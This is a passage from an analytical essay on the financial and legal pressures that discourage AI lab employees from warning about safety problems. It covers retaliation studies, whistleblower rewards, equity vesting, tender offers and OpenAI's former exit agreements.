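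The 82% comes from only 17 people. A much larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), drew on lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. According to the employees' filings, the company retaliated in all but 21% of cases and fired the employee in more than a third. People suing their employer have a reason to describe it harshly, so the true rate of retaliation may be lower.

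A p of 0.6 is therefore plausible for someone whose warning ends in a lawsuit or a newspaper, but it is probably too high for a first conversation with a manager. An employee who reports a problem, sees her boss fix it and goes back to work rarely appears in a court file or on a list of famous whistleblowers. With a p of 0.1, the engineer in the example would expect to lose $188,000, not counting C.

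But an employee who first reports a concern internally may later take it outside the organisation. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, yet at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Employees in the False Claims Act cases said companies had mostly ignored their complaints and had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. An employee deciding whether to talk to her manager may reasonably consider what she would do if the manager ignored her.

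### How large the losses are

Dey and colleagues also tracked whistleblowers over time, and their results are less bleak than the retaliation figures. Using public records on up to 1,168 people, they compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6% lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They found no increase in bankruptcies and no meaningful differences in divorces or legal trouble.

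On average, 89 whistleblowers with career histories on a professional networking site had a new job within about a year, and for 52% it was as good as the old one or better. However, 35% had changed industry, and people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile up to date. The income data can also miss losses, because the public records gave only the median income of each person's neighbourhood, which would stay the same if someone lost a third of her salary but didn't move.

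*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a shorter account of the same research by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, adds that rank-and-file employees bore most of the costs, while middle and senior managers didn't appear to lose much. That may be because managers had savings and contacts, but the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

These results suggest that $2 million could overstate the loss for some lab employees. An engineer who earned Anthropic's median pay of about $557,000, including equity, and lost 8.6% of it each year would be about $48,000 a year worse off, or $480,000 over ten years. Her loss would reach $2 million only if she also forfeited shares that had risen steeply since the company granted them, or left the industry for good. Both could happen at a frontier lab, but neither was typical for the people in these lawsuits.

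### Whether lower costs bring more warnings

A researcher could test whether the prospect of such losses keeps people quiet by finding a change, unrelated to any misconduct, that gave some workers more or less to lose by speaking up, and comparing them with workers it didn't affect.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) come closest to this. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly and so reduce L. After benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints had merit. The effects were concentrated in companies with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was probably more likely.

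The model predicts that last result, because a smaller L makes little difference where p is already close to zero. If more generous benefits had simply made workers more willing to complain, complaints should have risen at considerate employers as well.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI companies. Unemployment benefits replace part of a worker's wages for a limited time, and they would matter little to someone who could lose millions in equity. The study supports the general claim that what employees stand to lose affects whether they warn, but it can't show how many lab employees would speak up if their shares were safe.

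Evidence suggests that legal rights also help. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examined US states that adopted the "public policy" exception, which also protects workers who claim compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the exception accounts for 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The study measured injuries rather than reports, so they may have fallen because workers complained more or because employers took more care.

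Dyck and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. The act was less than three years old when their sample ended, and they had few employee whistleblowers to compare, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Even if there was no effect, the two results are compatible, because protection from dismissal could matter much more to a factory worker who would otherwise lose her wages than to a finance executive whose reputation and bonus are also at stake.

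### Conscience and the people who stayed silent

Some people would object that whistleblowers act from conscience, so what they stand to lose hardly matters, and neither does compensation. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied acted partly for moral reasons. Beri and Baker also cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they could have received large rewards.

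In the model, conscience makes an employee value warning more, but it doesn't remove the cost. Suppose 100 employees learn of the same danger and all care about it for moral reasons, and the value they place on warning is spread evenly between zero and $2 million. If warning costs $1,128,000, about 44 of them speak. If it costs $564,000, about 72 do. Someone who interviewed only the speakers would find in both cases that they had all acted from conscience, and would not learn that the cost determined whether about 28 of the employees spoke.

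Beri and Baker recognised this problem and tried to collect information about colleagues who knew and said nothing, but it was too patchy to publish. Their data do show that many who spoke had hesitated. At least 43% of them feared retaliation, at least 47% worried about losing social standing, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Some of their silent colleagues very likely shared these worries.

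The objection is right about some people, since a person who thinks keeping quiet would make her complicit in a disaster may not weigh the personal consequences at all. There may be enough such people at AI companies that the most serious dangers become known anyway, and several lab employees have resigned or criticised their employers at real financial risk. But relying on them works only if one of them has seen the relevant test result. At least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied also had some kind of grudge, so conscience was often not their only motive.

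### Paying people to report

A reward adds to the benefit of warning. In US securities cases, the whistleblower receives 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, the share is 15 to 30%.

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the other industry differences they could measure. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees who expose fraud there can often sue under the False Claims Act and claim a share of the money recovered. Those in the sample whose suits succeeded collected $46.7 million on average.

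Dey and colleagues had a better test, based on three federal appeals court decisions made at different times. Each decision increased what False Claims Act whistleblowers could expect to gain, but only in the districts under that court. Those districts then received 6.9% more lawsuits than they otherwise would have. Government investigations also ran 36.5% longer and more cases ended in settlement, which suggests that the extra money didn't mainly attract people with bad cases. Employees also remained as likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

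Rewards seem to work, but an increase of 6.9% is modest, and most of these whistleblowers would apparently have sued without the extra incentive. This partly supports the argument that people warn out of conscience.

A reward can also cover what the whistleblower loses. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, which is roughly three years' salary for a rank-and-file employee and far more than the annual loss of income they measured. The median Anthropic engineer earns $140,000 in about three months. Beri and Baker therefore suggest giving AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalties than the SEC pays, unless the penalties are very large.

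SEC awards are bigger but uncertain. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, an average of about $1.25 million. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a post on a whistleblower law firm's website, reports 65 awards totalling more than $158 million for the following year, an average of about $2.4 million. Either average would cover the engineer's expected loss of $1,128,000 if she could count on receiving it. But the SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and even without the roughly 12,000 that came from two people, there were more than 300 tips for every award.

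Some of the SEC's conditions could be a particular problem for AI researchers. In fiscal 2025 the agency reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A researcher who helped to train a dangerous model and spent six months wondering whether to report it might have an award reduced for both reasons.

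The larger difficulty is that the reward is a share of a fine. If a company takes a grave risk without breaking any law, there is no fine and so no reward. An employee can receive nothing even when the company has broken the law. In one case in fiscal 2025, a whistleblower's information substantially advanced an SEC investigation, but the agency paid no award because it had collected no money.

Suppose the law did allow a fine and the engineer were certain to receive a share of it. To cover her expected loss of $1,128,000, the fine would have to be at least $3.76 million if her share was 30%, or $11.28 million if it was 10%. If she instead gave the case a one-in-ten chance of success, those figures would be $37.6 million and $112.8 million. The SEC (2026) obtained civil penalties of $343 million in all of fiscal 2026, across every kind of securities case.

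The most useful warning about an AI model comes before the company releases it, when there may be no victims, no losses and no completed offence. But a reward set as a percentage of the penalty pays more once the violation has grown. The SEC reduces awards for delay, which weakens the incentive to wait, but there is still no fine to share if the danger never materialises.

Critics also worry that rewards make colleagues suspicious of one another. Dyck and colleagues knew of no sign of this in industries that already had rewards but thought it deserved further study, according to NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), which summarizes an early version of their research. At a lab, where safety staff depend on product teams to show them unfinished work, even a little suspicion could be harmful. Payment might also weaken the moral motive to report, though Beri and Baker say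 experiments on this have had conflicting results.

When no fine is due, reducing the employee's loss may make more sense than paying a reward. The unemployment benefits that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied did this without anyone having to prove a violation or collect a penalty. A similar scheme for lab employees might guarantee part of their income, or let them keep shares that would otherwise lapse, while an independent body examined the warning. It would need to cover far more than unemployment insurance does, and someone would have to pay for it. It would also have to exclude people who raised a flimsy concern just before the company was going to dismiss them anyway.

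## How shares in the company raise the price of speaking

Equity can make a warning more expensive for an employee in three ways. If she resigns or the company fires her, she forfeits her unvested equity. If most of her household's wealth is in the company's shares, a bad year can threaten her job and her savings at the same time. And her warning might lower the price of the shares that she and her colleagues own.

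In the earlier model, forfeiture is part of L, the loss from retaliation, so it matters only if the company retaliates or she feels she has to leave. A fall in the share price is part of C, because it can happen even if her managers welcome her warning. Either loss is harder to bear when her wealth is concentrated in company shares.

### Vesting and the cliff

Employees come to own their equity grants on a vesting schedule. Many schedules begin with a cliff, a period in which nothing vests, so anyone who leaves before it ends gets none of the grant. Staff usually wait a year for the first 25%, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025).

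Suppose a company grants an engineer $4 million of equity, which she earns evenly over four years. The table shows how much she keeps if she leaves, assuming the share price hasn't changed.

| Time of leaving | 12-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | $0 | $0 | $333,000 |
| Month 6 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Month 12 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Month 24 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

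If no shares vest until an employee has worked for six months, an engineer who discovers a danger in month four can gain $500,000 by saying nothing for two months. This gives the engineer a reason to delay a warning rather than drop it, but the company may release the model in the meantime.

After the cliff, the amount she would forfeit depends mostly on the share price. At month 24, half of her grant is still unvested, and if the price has tripled, that half is worth $6 million. The vested half has also tripled in value, but she would normally keep it.

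She would have had to work two more years to earn the unvested half, now worth $6 million. If a rival offered her the same $4 million four-year grant at today's prices, she would earn $2 million of equity there over those two years, so leaving would make her $4 million worse off. Had the share price stayed flat, the rival's offer would have replaced everything she gave up. Employees who joined before a steep rise therefore have the most to lose from forfeiture, even if they could easily find another job.

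Anthropic's share price has risen far more steeply than in this example. Companies usually set an option's exercise price near the estimated value of a share when they grant it. The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options is $2.91, compared with a share price of $83 at the listing. The restricted stock units were worth about $85 billion at the listing price, and none had met their service condition, according to EconoTimes. A dismissed employee could therefore have lost an average of $16 million, before counting any unvested options, which is eight times the $2 million loss in the earlier worked example.

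OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the waiting period before new hires' shares begin to vest, from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end it, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, who cites the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar change in the summer of 2025, which could mean a shorter cliff or none. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026, according to a researcher who left that month.

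Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's applications chief, reportedly told staff that the change would let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before any equity vested. She was presumably thinking of ambitious projects, but the same reasoning applies to an unwelcome safety report. The change removes only a small part of the cost, though, because an engineer who left in month four would now keep $333,000 of a $4 million grant and still forfeit the rest.

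### Wealth held in one company

Staff at the leading labs now hold equity in some of the world's most valuable companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at its listing at about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI's latest, reduced target for a private valuation at $1.25 trillion. Estimates of Anthropic's value depend on which shares are included. The 13.4 billion shares that existed after the offering are worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each, and higher figures probably include shares the company has promised but not yet issued.

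xAI has no separate valuation of this kind, because SpaceX now owns it, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes. SpaceX listed at $1.77 trillion, and roughly 400 of its current and former employees ended up with stakes worth more than $100 million. But SpaceX also builds rockets, so its figures are a poor guide to what an xAI researcher holds.

OpenAI's average of $1.5 million per employee covers only one year's stock-based pay, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's $43.9 million. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that at least 400 early Anthropic hires stood to hold $100 million or more. A few days later, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) put the total gain for staff at $430 billion, nearly twice the sum implied by the prospectus. The prospectus calculation left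 out shares that employees already owned outright, which may explain some of the gap.

Wealth held in one company's shares can change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a drop that MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) links to the billions of shares due to reach the market. An employee with the average package, about 528,000 shares, would have lost some $12 million on paper in two days. Wealth advisers describe many Anthropic employees as very confident in the company but anxious about price swings and eager to turn shares into cash, according to 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

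An employee with most of her wealth in company shares would have good reason to avoid anything that might make their value more uncertain. If 90% of her wealth is in the company, a 20% fall in the share price costs her 18% of it, while a colleague with 10% of his wealth in the company would lose 2%. A scandal could also lead the company to cut jobs, so she might lose her salary just as her savings shrank.

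### A warning that lowers the price

Anthropic's leaders seem to think that equity could affect how staff react to safety decisions. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly told the company they would not be happy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that the large sums at stake will make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission.

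An employee who warns faces a milder version of the same question. If she holds the average Anthropic package and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her warning would cut the share price by 10%, her expected loss is 1% of her holding, or about $439,000. A law against retaliation doesn't protect her from this loss, because nobody has retaliated, and neither does anonymity. The loss also grows with the effect of her warning, since one that everyone ignores would not move the price.

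Her colleagues would lose money too. Each 1% fall in the share price cuts the value of the options and restricted units held by Anthropic's staff by about $2.3 billion. An employee who would gladly accept her own loss might still hesitate to impose losses on the people she works with.

However, shareholders can also gain from a warning. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the reasoning in the case of fraud: long-term owners benefit when someone stops an abuse before it gets worse, so executives who own stock should be more willing to report it. A dangerous model could likewise cost a company much more after a disaster than before one, so on this view a warning causes a smaller loss sooner but may prevent a larger one.

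That reasoning appeals most to an employee who plans to hold her shares for years. If she hopes to sell next month, she would make more money if the bad news came out after the sale. Securities law forbids her to trade on important information that isn't public, but she can stay silent and still sell legally on a schedule she set before she learned of the danger.

The effect should be weaker at companies where AI is only part of the business. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, and xAI is only one part of SpaceX. A warning about a single model would probably move Alphabet's or SpaceX's share price less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

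### Jacob Coxon's unvested shares

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, publicly warning that AI could end humanity. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, according to Coxon, staff had to stay for six months before any stock vested, so he left before receiving any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", a common suspicion about warnings from AI companies, and giving up his equity made this easier to believe. A researcher who says that a product could end humanity is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. Whether a warning lowers the share price may therefore depend on what it says. A general warning about superhuman AI might raise the price, while evidence that a company had faked a safety test would probably lower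 it.

Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, when he accused AI labs in general of gambling with people's lives. If his warning hurt the industry's value, it hurt the value of his own shares too. It is harder to argue that he stood to gain from a rival's embarrassment, because he did not criticise Anthropic alone and told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The OpenAI shares may also have made it easier for him to leave. The headline on Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years of work at "the lab", which must include OpenAI if he spent only four months at Anthropic. His time at OpenAI would then have been long enough for more than half of a typical four-year grant to vest.

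The size of his Anthropic grant isn't public. If it had been the $4 million grant in the example, waiting two months would have earned him $500,000, and the rest would have taken several years of work. His case shows that forfeiture doesn't deter everyone, but it is weak evidence about how many people are deterred, because anyone who stayed until month six and then kept quiet would not have been in the news.

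His timing is also ambiguous. He may have found it easier to leave because he had not yet earned anything at Anthropic, or he may have left when he did because he had only just seen what worried him. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. If forfeiture matters, resignations should be common among people who have earned nothing yet and people whose stock has vested, and rarer among those who have earned half of a large grant, but a handful of cases can't establish that pattern.

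Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger was still an employee, and the listing was about ten weeks away. His seniority and strong reputation may have given him less to fear from managers than most staff had, but they did not protect him from a fall in the share price.

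The two researchers' warnings did not visibly ruin the listing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would describe the end of civilisation among the risks in the offering documents. Anthropic (2026) had raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and was worth considerably more when it listed in November. It fell short of the $2 trillion it had reportedly aimed for in August, but investors had other worries, including the company's spending and the summer's security incidents. The warnings' effect on the price could have been anywhere from nothing to many billions of dollars.

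### Stock options and silence about fraud

The best-known study of whether equity keeps employees silent concerns accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined companies whose shareholders had sued them over their financial reports. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 US companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*. The researchers compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary employees with those granted at similar companies, and with those the same companies granted in years without violations.

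An employee who exposes fraud at her company may make her own stock options worthless. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, and an option is worth only the amount by which that price exceeds the option's exercise price.

The misreporting companies gave ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Fortune (2017) gives the difference as 14%, much smaller than the gap between those averages, presumably because that figure allows for other differences between the companies. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options during the violation were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Call and colleagues concluded that the grants were consistent with managers trying to discourage whistleblowing.

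Sloan (2016), in a published reply titled *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the findings intriguing but the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. The study did not observe managers deciding to buy silence or employees deciding to stay silent. A fast-growing company might both exaggerate its profits and pay staff in options because it is short of cash. Managers who know the company's shares are overpriced might also see them as a cheap way to pay people. In either case, the extra options would appear alongside fraud even if no one intended them as a bribe.

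It is also unclear why a company would grant options to its whole workforce when only a few employees knew about the fraud. But the sample may understate how well options prevent whistleblowing. If a company's options kept everyone quiet and shareholders never found out about the fraud, they would not have sued, and the company would not be in the data.

Later research doesn't settle the question. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, who found that unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing, so employees who are free to sell their shares may still stay silent. This research often concerns executives, and Holderness et al. (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, caution that findings about executives' equity may not apply to ordinary staff.

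The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect because most of Anthropic's staff equity behaves like ordinary shares, so only an enormous scandal would wipe it out. If Anthropic's share price fell by 10% from $83, an option to buy at $80 would go from being worth $3 if exercised to being worth nothing. An option with the average exercise price of $2.91 would lose only about 10% of its value, and restricted units would lose 10%. Fraud also affects the share price more directly than most safety problems do, since misreporting is often meant to raise it.

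The study makes it plausible that ordinary employees, not just executives, respond to the value of their equity. It doesn't show that AI companies grant equity to keep people quiet. They have an obvious innocent reason to be generous, since they compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

### Employees who can afford to speak

Equity may also make speaking easier. Someone who has sold enough shares that she never needs to work again can pay her own lawyers, wait years for a court ruling and ignore a hostile reference. Most whistleblowers in other industries had far less financial security, and the earlier evidence on unemployment benefits suggests that people report more when losing their job would do them less financial harm.

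Many lab employees have reached this position. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out about $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of at most $11 million each before tax. An employee who kept $10 million and earned 4% a year on it would have $400,000 a year without working, which is near the top of the base salary range Anthropic advertises for a staff software engineer ($320,000 to $405,000).

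Forfeiture is also less of a threat to employees who already have cash. An engineer with $6 million of unvested equity and $200,000 in savings would lose 97% of her wealth if she forfeited the equity. A colleague with the same amount of unvested equity and $20 million in the bank would lose 23% of his, which would hardly change how he lives.

If this argument is right, the labs' generosity has made some employees unusually independent, and the long-serving staff who know most about how the company works can also best afford to criticise it. The researchers Curi described, who have openly challenged their companies' leaders, are consistent with the argument, but their value to rival employers could explain their confidence just as well.

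But wealth makes it as easy to leave quietly as to speak. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the newly rich would leave. An uneasy researcher who retires at 35 can no longer see the next model's test results, and her successor may be a recent hire with a mortgage and no vested shares. A lab could lose its most independent staff this way without retaliating against anyone.

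Staff who stay usually receive new grants, so they may always have something left to forfeit. Few have sold all their shares. Anthropic's seven founders each raised about $280 million by selling shares in the listing, according to 虎嗅网, while ordinary employees faced strict limits on sales. A person with $5 million in cash and $40 million in shares has no financial need, but much of her wealth still depends on the company's reputation. Whether she speaks may depend on whether she sees herself as already rich or as still waiting to collect most of her fortune.

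### Shares promised to charity

Some employees plan to give away much of their equity, which might seem to remove the financial reason to stay silent. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of theirs, and 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the staff take part in the company's scheme for matching share donations. Many early employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tension between effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the listing.

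A pledge can give a generous employee a moral reason to protect the share price. Suppose she holds $10 million of shares, has promised half of them to charity, and works for a company that matches her gift one for one. If the price falls by 10%, she loses $500,000 and the charities lose $1 million. She may think of the vaccines or research that the $1 million would have funded. If the company dismisses her before pledged shares vest, the charities could lose those shares too.

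This mechanism is plausible but undocumented, and it might not be strong. Someone who gives away half her fortune to help strangers probably also cares about strangers whom a dangerous model might kill. She may conclude that preventing a disaster is worth more than any donation. A pledge is most likely to discourage her from warning when she is unsure of the danger but sure of the good her donation would do. Once a charity has sold the shares, a warning can no longer affect that money, so the timing of the gift matters as well as its size.

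### Which effect matters to whom

Forfeiture should weigh most on an employee who joined a year or two before a steep rise in the share price and has little cash. It matters less to someone without an old grant made at a low share price, because a rival could offer her much the same. It doesn't affect former employees unless the company can take back what they have already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo faced that threat when he refused to sign his exit papers.

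Having most of their wealth in company shares is the larger problem for people with a lot of vested equity that they can't yet sell, such as long-serving staff at OpenAI. The problem shrinks as they sell, so an employee who has turned most of her shares into cash may hardly notice a forfeiture that would ruin a colleague who hasn't sold.

Fear of lowering the share price should matter most to people with large holdings shortly before a sale, and when a warning contains specific bad news. It can also keep a former employee quiet long after the company can no longer fire her. A company could remove much of the threat of forfeiture by letting an employee's grant keep vesting while someone independent investigates her complaint. That wouldn't help an employee who is afraid of lowering the share price, because she would need to sell her shares before speaking.

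## Exit agreements and company control over selling shares

An employee who leaves normally keeps her vested equity, but if the company is private, her contract usually forbids her to sell to an outsider without the company's consent. A former employer she has criticised may therefore be able to stop her from selling. Until the company goes public or arranges a sale, she may still need a salary even if her shares make her a millionaire on paper.

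This dependence can last for years after she leaves, giving the company a way to retaliate against someone it can no longer fire. Until May 2024, OpenAI went further and told departing staff they could lose their vested equity unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company.

### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, a private company lets holders of its equity sell to buyers it has chosen. The company agrees on a price and a total amount with the buyers, and decides who may sell and how much. Eligible holders then have until a deadline to say how much they want to sell. If they offer more than the buyers will take, the sale is oversubscribed, and the company's priority rules determine whose shares go unsold.

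One example is the December 2024 sale of OpenAI shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, got the terms from a source with knowledge of the deal.

| Term | Who normally sets it | OpenAI, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and total | Company and buyer | SoftBank, up to $1.6 billion |
| Price | Company and buyer | $210 per share |
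| Date | Company and buyer | Holders had to decide by 24 December |
| Eligibility | Company | People whose equity grants were more than two years old |
| Limit per person | Company | $10 million |
| Priority | Company | Current staff first, with at least $2 million for each former employee |

The company had more than 2,000 staff, and about 400 current and former employees stood to take part. American law gives a private company a lot of freedom to choose who can sell. A tender offer must stay open for at least 20 business days, but generally only companies with publicly registered stock must include every holder of the same class of shares.

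The priority rule could have greatly reduced how much stock former employees were able to sell. OpenAI put the eligible stock at $2 billion, which was $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. Suppose former employees held $600 million of it and everyone tried to sell everything. Current employees would have sold all $1.4 billion of theirs, leaving room for only $200 million from former employees, a third of what they held. If OpenAI had cut everyone back in proportion, both groups would have sold 80%. The guaranteed $2 million per person might have narrowed the gap, and some holders probably preferred to keep their shares.

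Missing a sale doesn't always make someone poorer. The December 2024 price valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and the company's latest target for a private valuation is about eight times that. A former employee shut out of the 2024 sale could have done very well by selling later. But she couldn't have known this at the time, and she couldn't have used the shares to buy a house or pay a lawyer. Most of her wealth would also have stayed in a company that might exclude her from its next sale.

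### OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024

OpenAI used to pay its staff partly in profit participation units, which were rights to a share of its future profits. For many employees, the units were worth more than their salary. Employees could sell the units only in tender offers that OpenAI hosted.

The paperwork that new employees signed also required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel their vested units. Unvested units went back to the company anyway. Few people seem to have thought much about this condition. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader could have assumed that OpenAI only wanted a promise not to sue.

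The document OpenAI gave departing employees went much further. It included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, so a former employee who criticised OpenAI decades later, even accurately and using public information, could have been in breach. It also restricted the hiring of former colleagues, sent disputes to private arbitration, barred "interference" with the company and required departing employees to keep the agreement itself confidential.

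That secrecy made the rest of the agreement more effective. Someone who had signed couldn't explain why she was declining to comment, so a journalist or regulator might have taken her silence for contentment. She also couldn't warn a friend who was about to join or leave OpenAI. Each departing employee had to work out alone whether the threat was serious.

Even after a former employee signed, OpenAI could exclude her from its tender offers, which took place about once a year. Someone who signed to avoid losing her units could therefore still fear exclusion from every later sale if she said something the company disliked.

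A court might not have enforced the agreement. An employee who had agreed to sign a general release without seeing its terms had arguably not agreed to lifelong silence. OpenAI would have had to argue that she had promised to sign a release with any terms it chose. But an employee with $2 million of units and an 80% chance of winning would still have faced an expected loss of $400,000, plus her legal costs.

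A non-disparagement agreement mainly deters public warnings. Employees leaving OpenAI could still lawfully make a confidential report to the SEC, but an employee who had just read that she must not disparage or interfere with the company may well not have known this.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. He refused to sign the exit agreement so he would remain free to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him equity worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

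His refusal also helped the public find out about the agreement. Because he hadn't signed, he had not promised to keep it secret, and he said publicly that he had given up the money to be able to speak.

Kokotajlo did not let the threat silence him, but he believed it enough to assume he would lose most of his family's savings. Many people equally concerned about AI risk could reasonably have decided differently, particularly if they had children to support or no other job lined up. Some may have thought they could do more good by keeping the money and giving part of it to safety research.

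### The leaked documents and OpenAI's reversal

Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it and called it embarrassing.

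A few days later Piper published internal documents that made this account harder to accept. They included papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Other documents showed that the company routinely told departing employees they had to sign an exit agreement to keep their units. In two cases it gave them seven days to do so. When one former employee declined and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned instead that he might be unable to sell them.

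Altman's signature shows that the power was part of OpenAI's formal equity terms, not just something an overzealous manager had put into a few letters. It doesn't prove that he knew how OpenAI used the papers, and he may have signed them without reading every clause.

OpenAI changed its position within a week of Piper's first article. It told staff that it had never taken away vested equity and never would, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". That assurance covered Kokotajlo. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry" for acting so late. It released former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. Such mutual promises are probably rare, but senior people are the most likely to have negotiated them and may know the most.

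The May announcement did not address who could take part in tender offers, or mention a clause that allowed OpenAI at any time to buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value". In June, after further criticism, OpenAI told employees it would let current and former staff participate equally in its annual sales.

### How an unused threat can silence people

OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled vested equity may well be true, and nobody has publicly produced a case to contradict it. But the lack of cancellations is weak evidence about whether the threat to cancel equity silenced people. If every departing employee believed the threat and signed the exit agreement, OpenAI never had to carry it out. There would also be no cancellations if OpenAI had never meant the threat.

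The company's threat can work even if an employee thinks it probably won't be carried out. Suppose she has $2 million of vested units and thinks she has a one in ten chance of losing them if she refuses to sign. Her expected loss from refusing is $200,000, while signing costs her nothing that day. If she has no criticism in mind when she signs, she may not notice that she has given up the right to criticize the company until she wants to do so years later.

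OpenAI's statement also addressed only its threat to cancel equity, not its threat to exclude people from share sales. A company can leave a critic out of a sale without taking her equity away, and she may never learn why. If she had recently made a protected disclosure, she would have to show that the exclusion was connected to it, whereas a fired employee can at least point to the date of her dismissal.

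If the agreements had been keeping people quiet, some should have spoken once OpenAI released them. Seven former OpenAI employees did sign the open letter of 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the company dropped the non-disparagement terms. But the scandal had also given them a new reason to speak and an audience, and the agreement had never bound one of the seven, Kokotajlo. Former employees did not make many detailed accusations, perhaps because confidentiality agreements still applied or because many had little to add. Beth Barnes, who signed such an agreement, recalled other pressures as stronger.

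### Terms for former staff today

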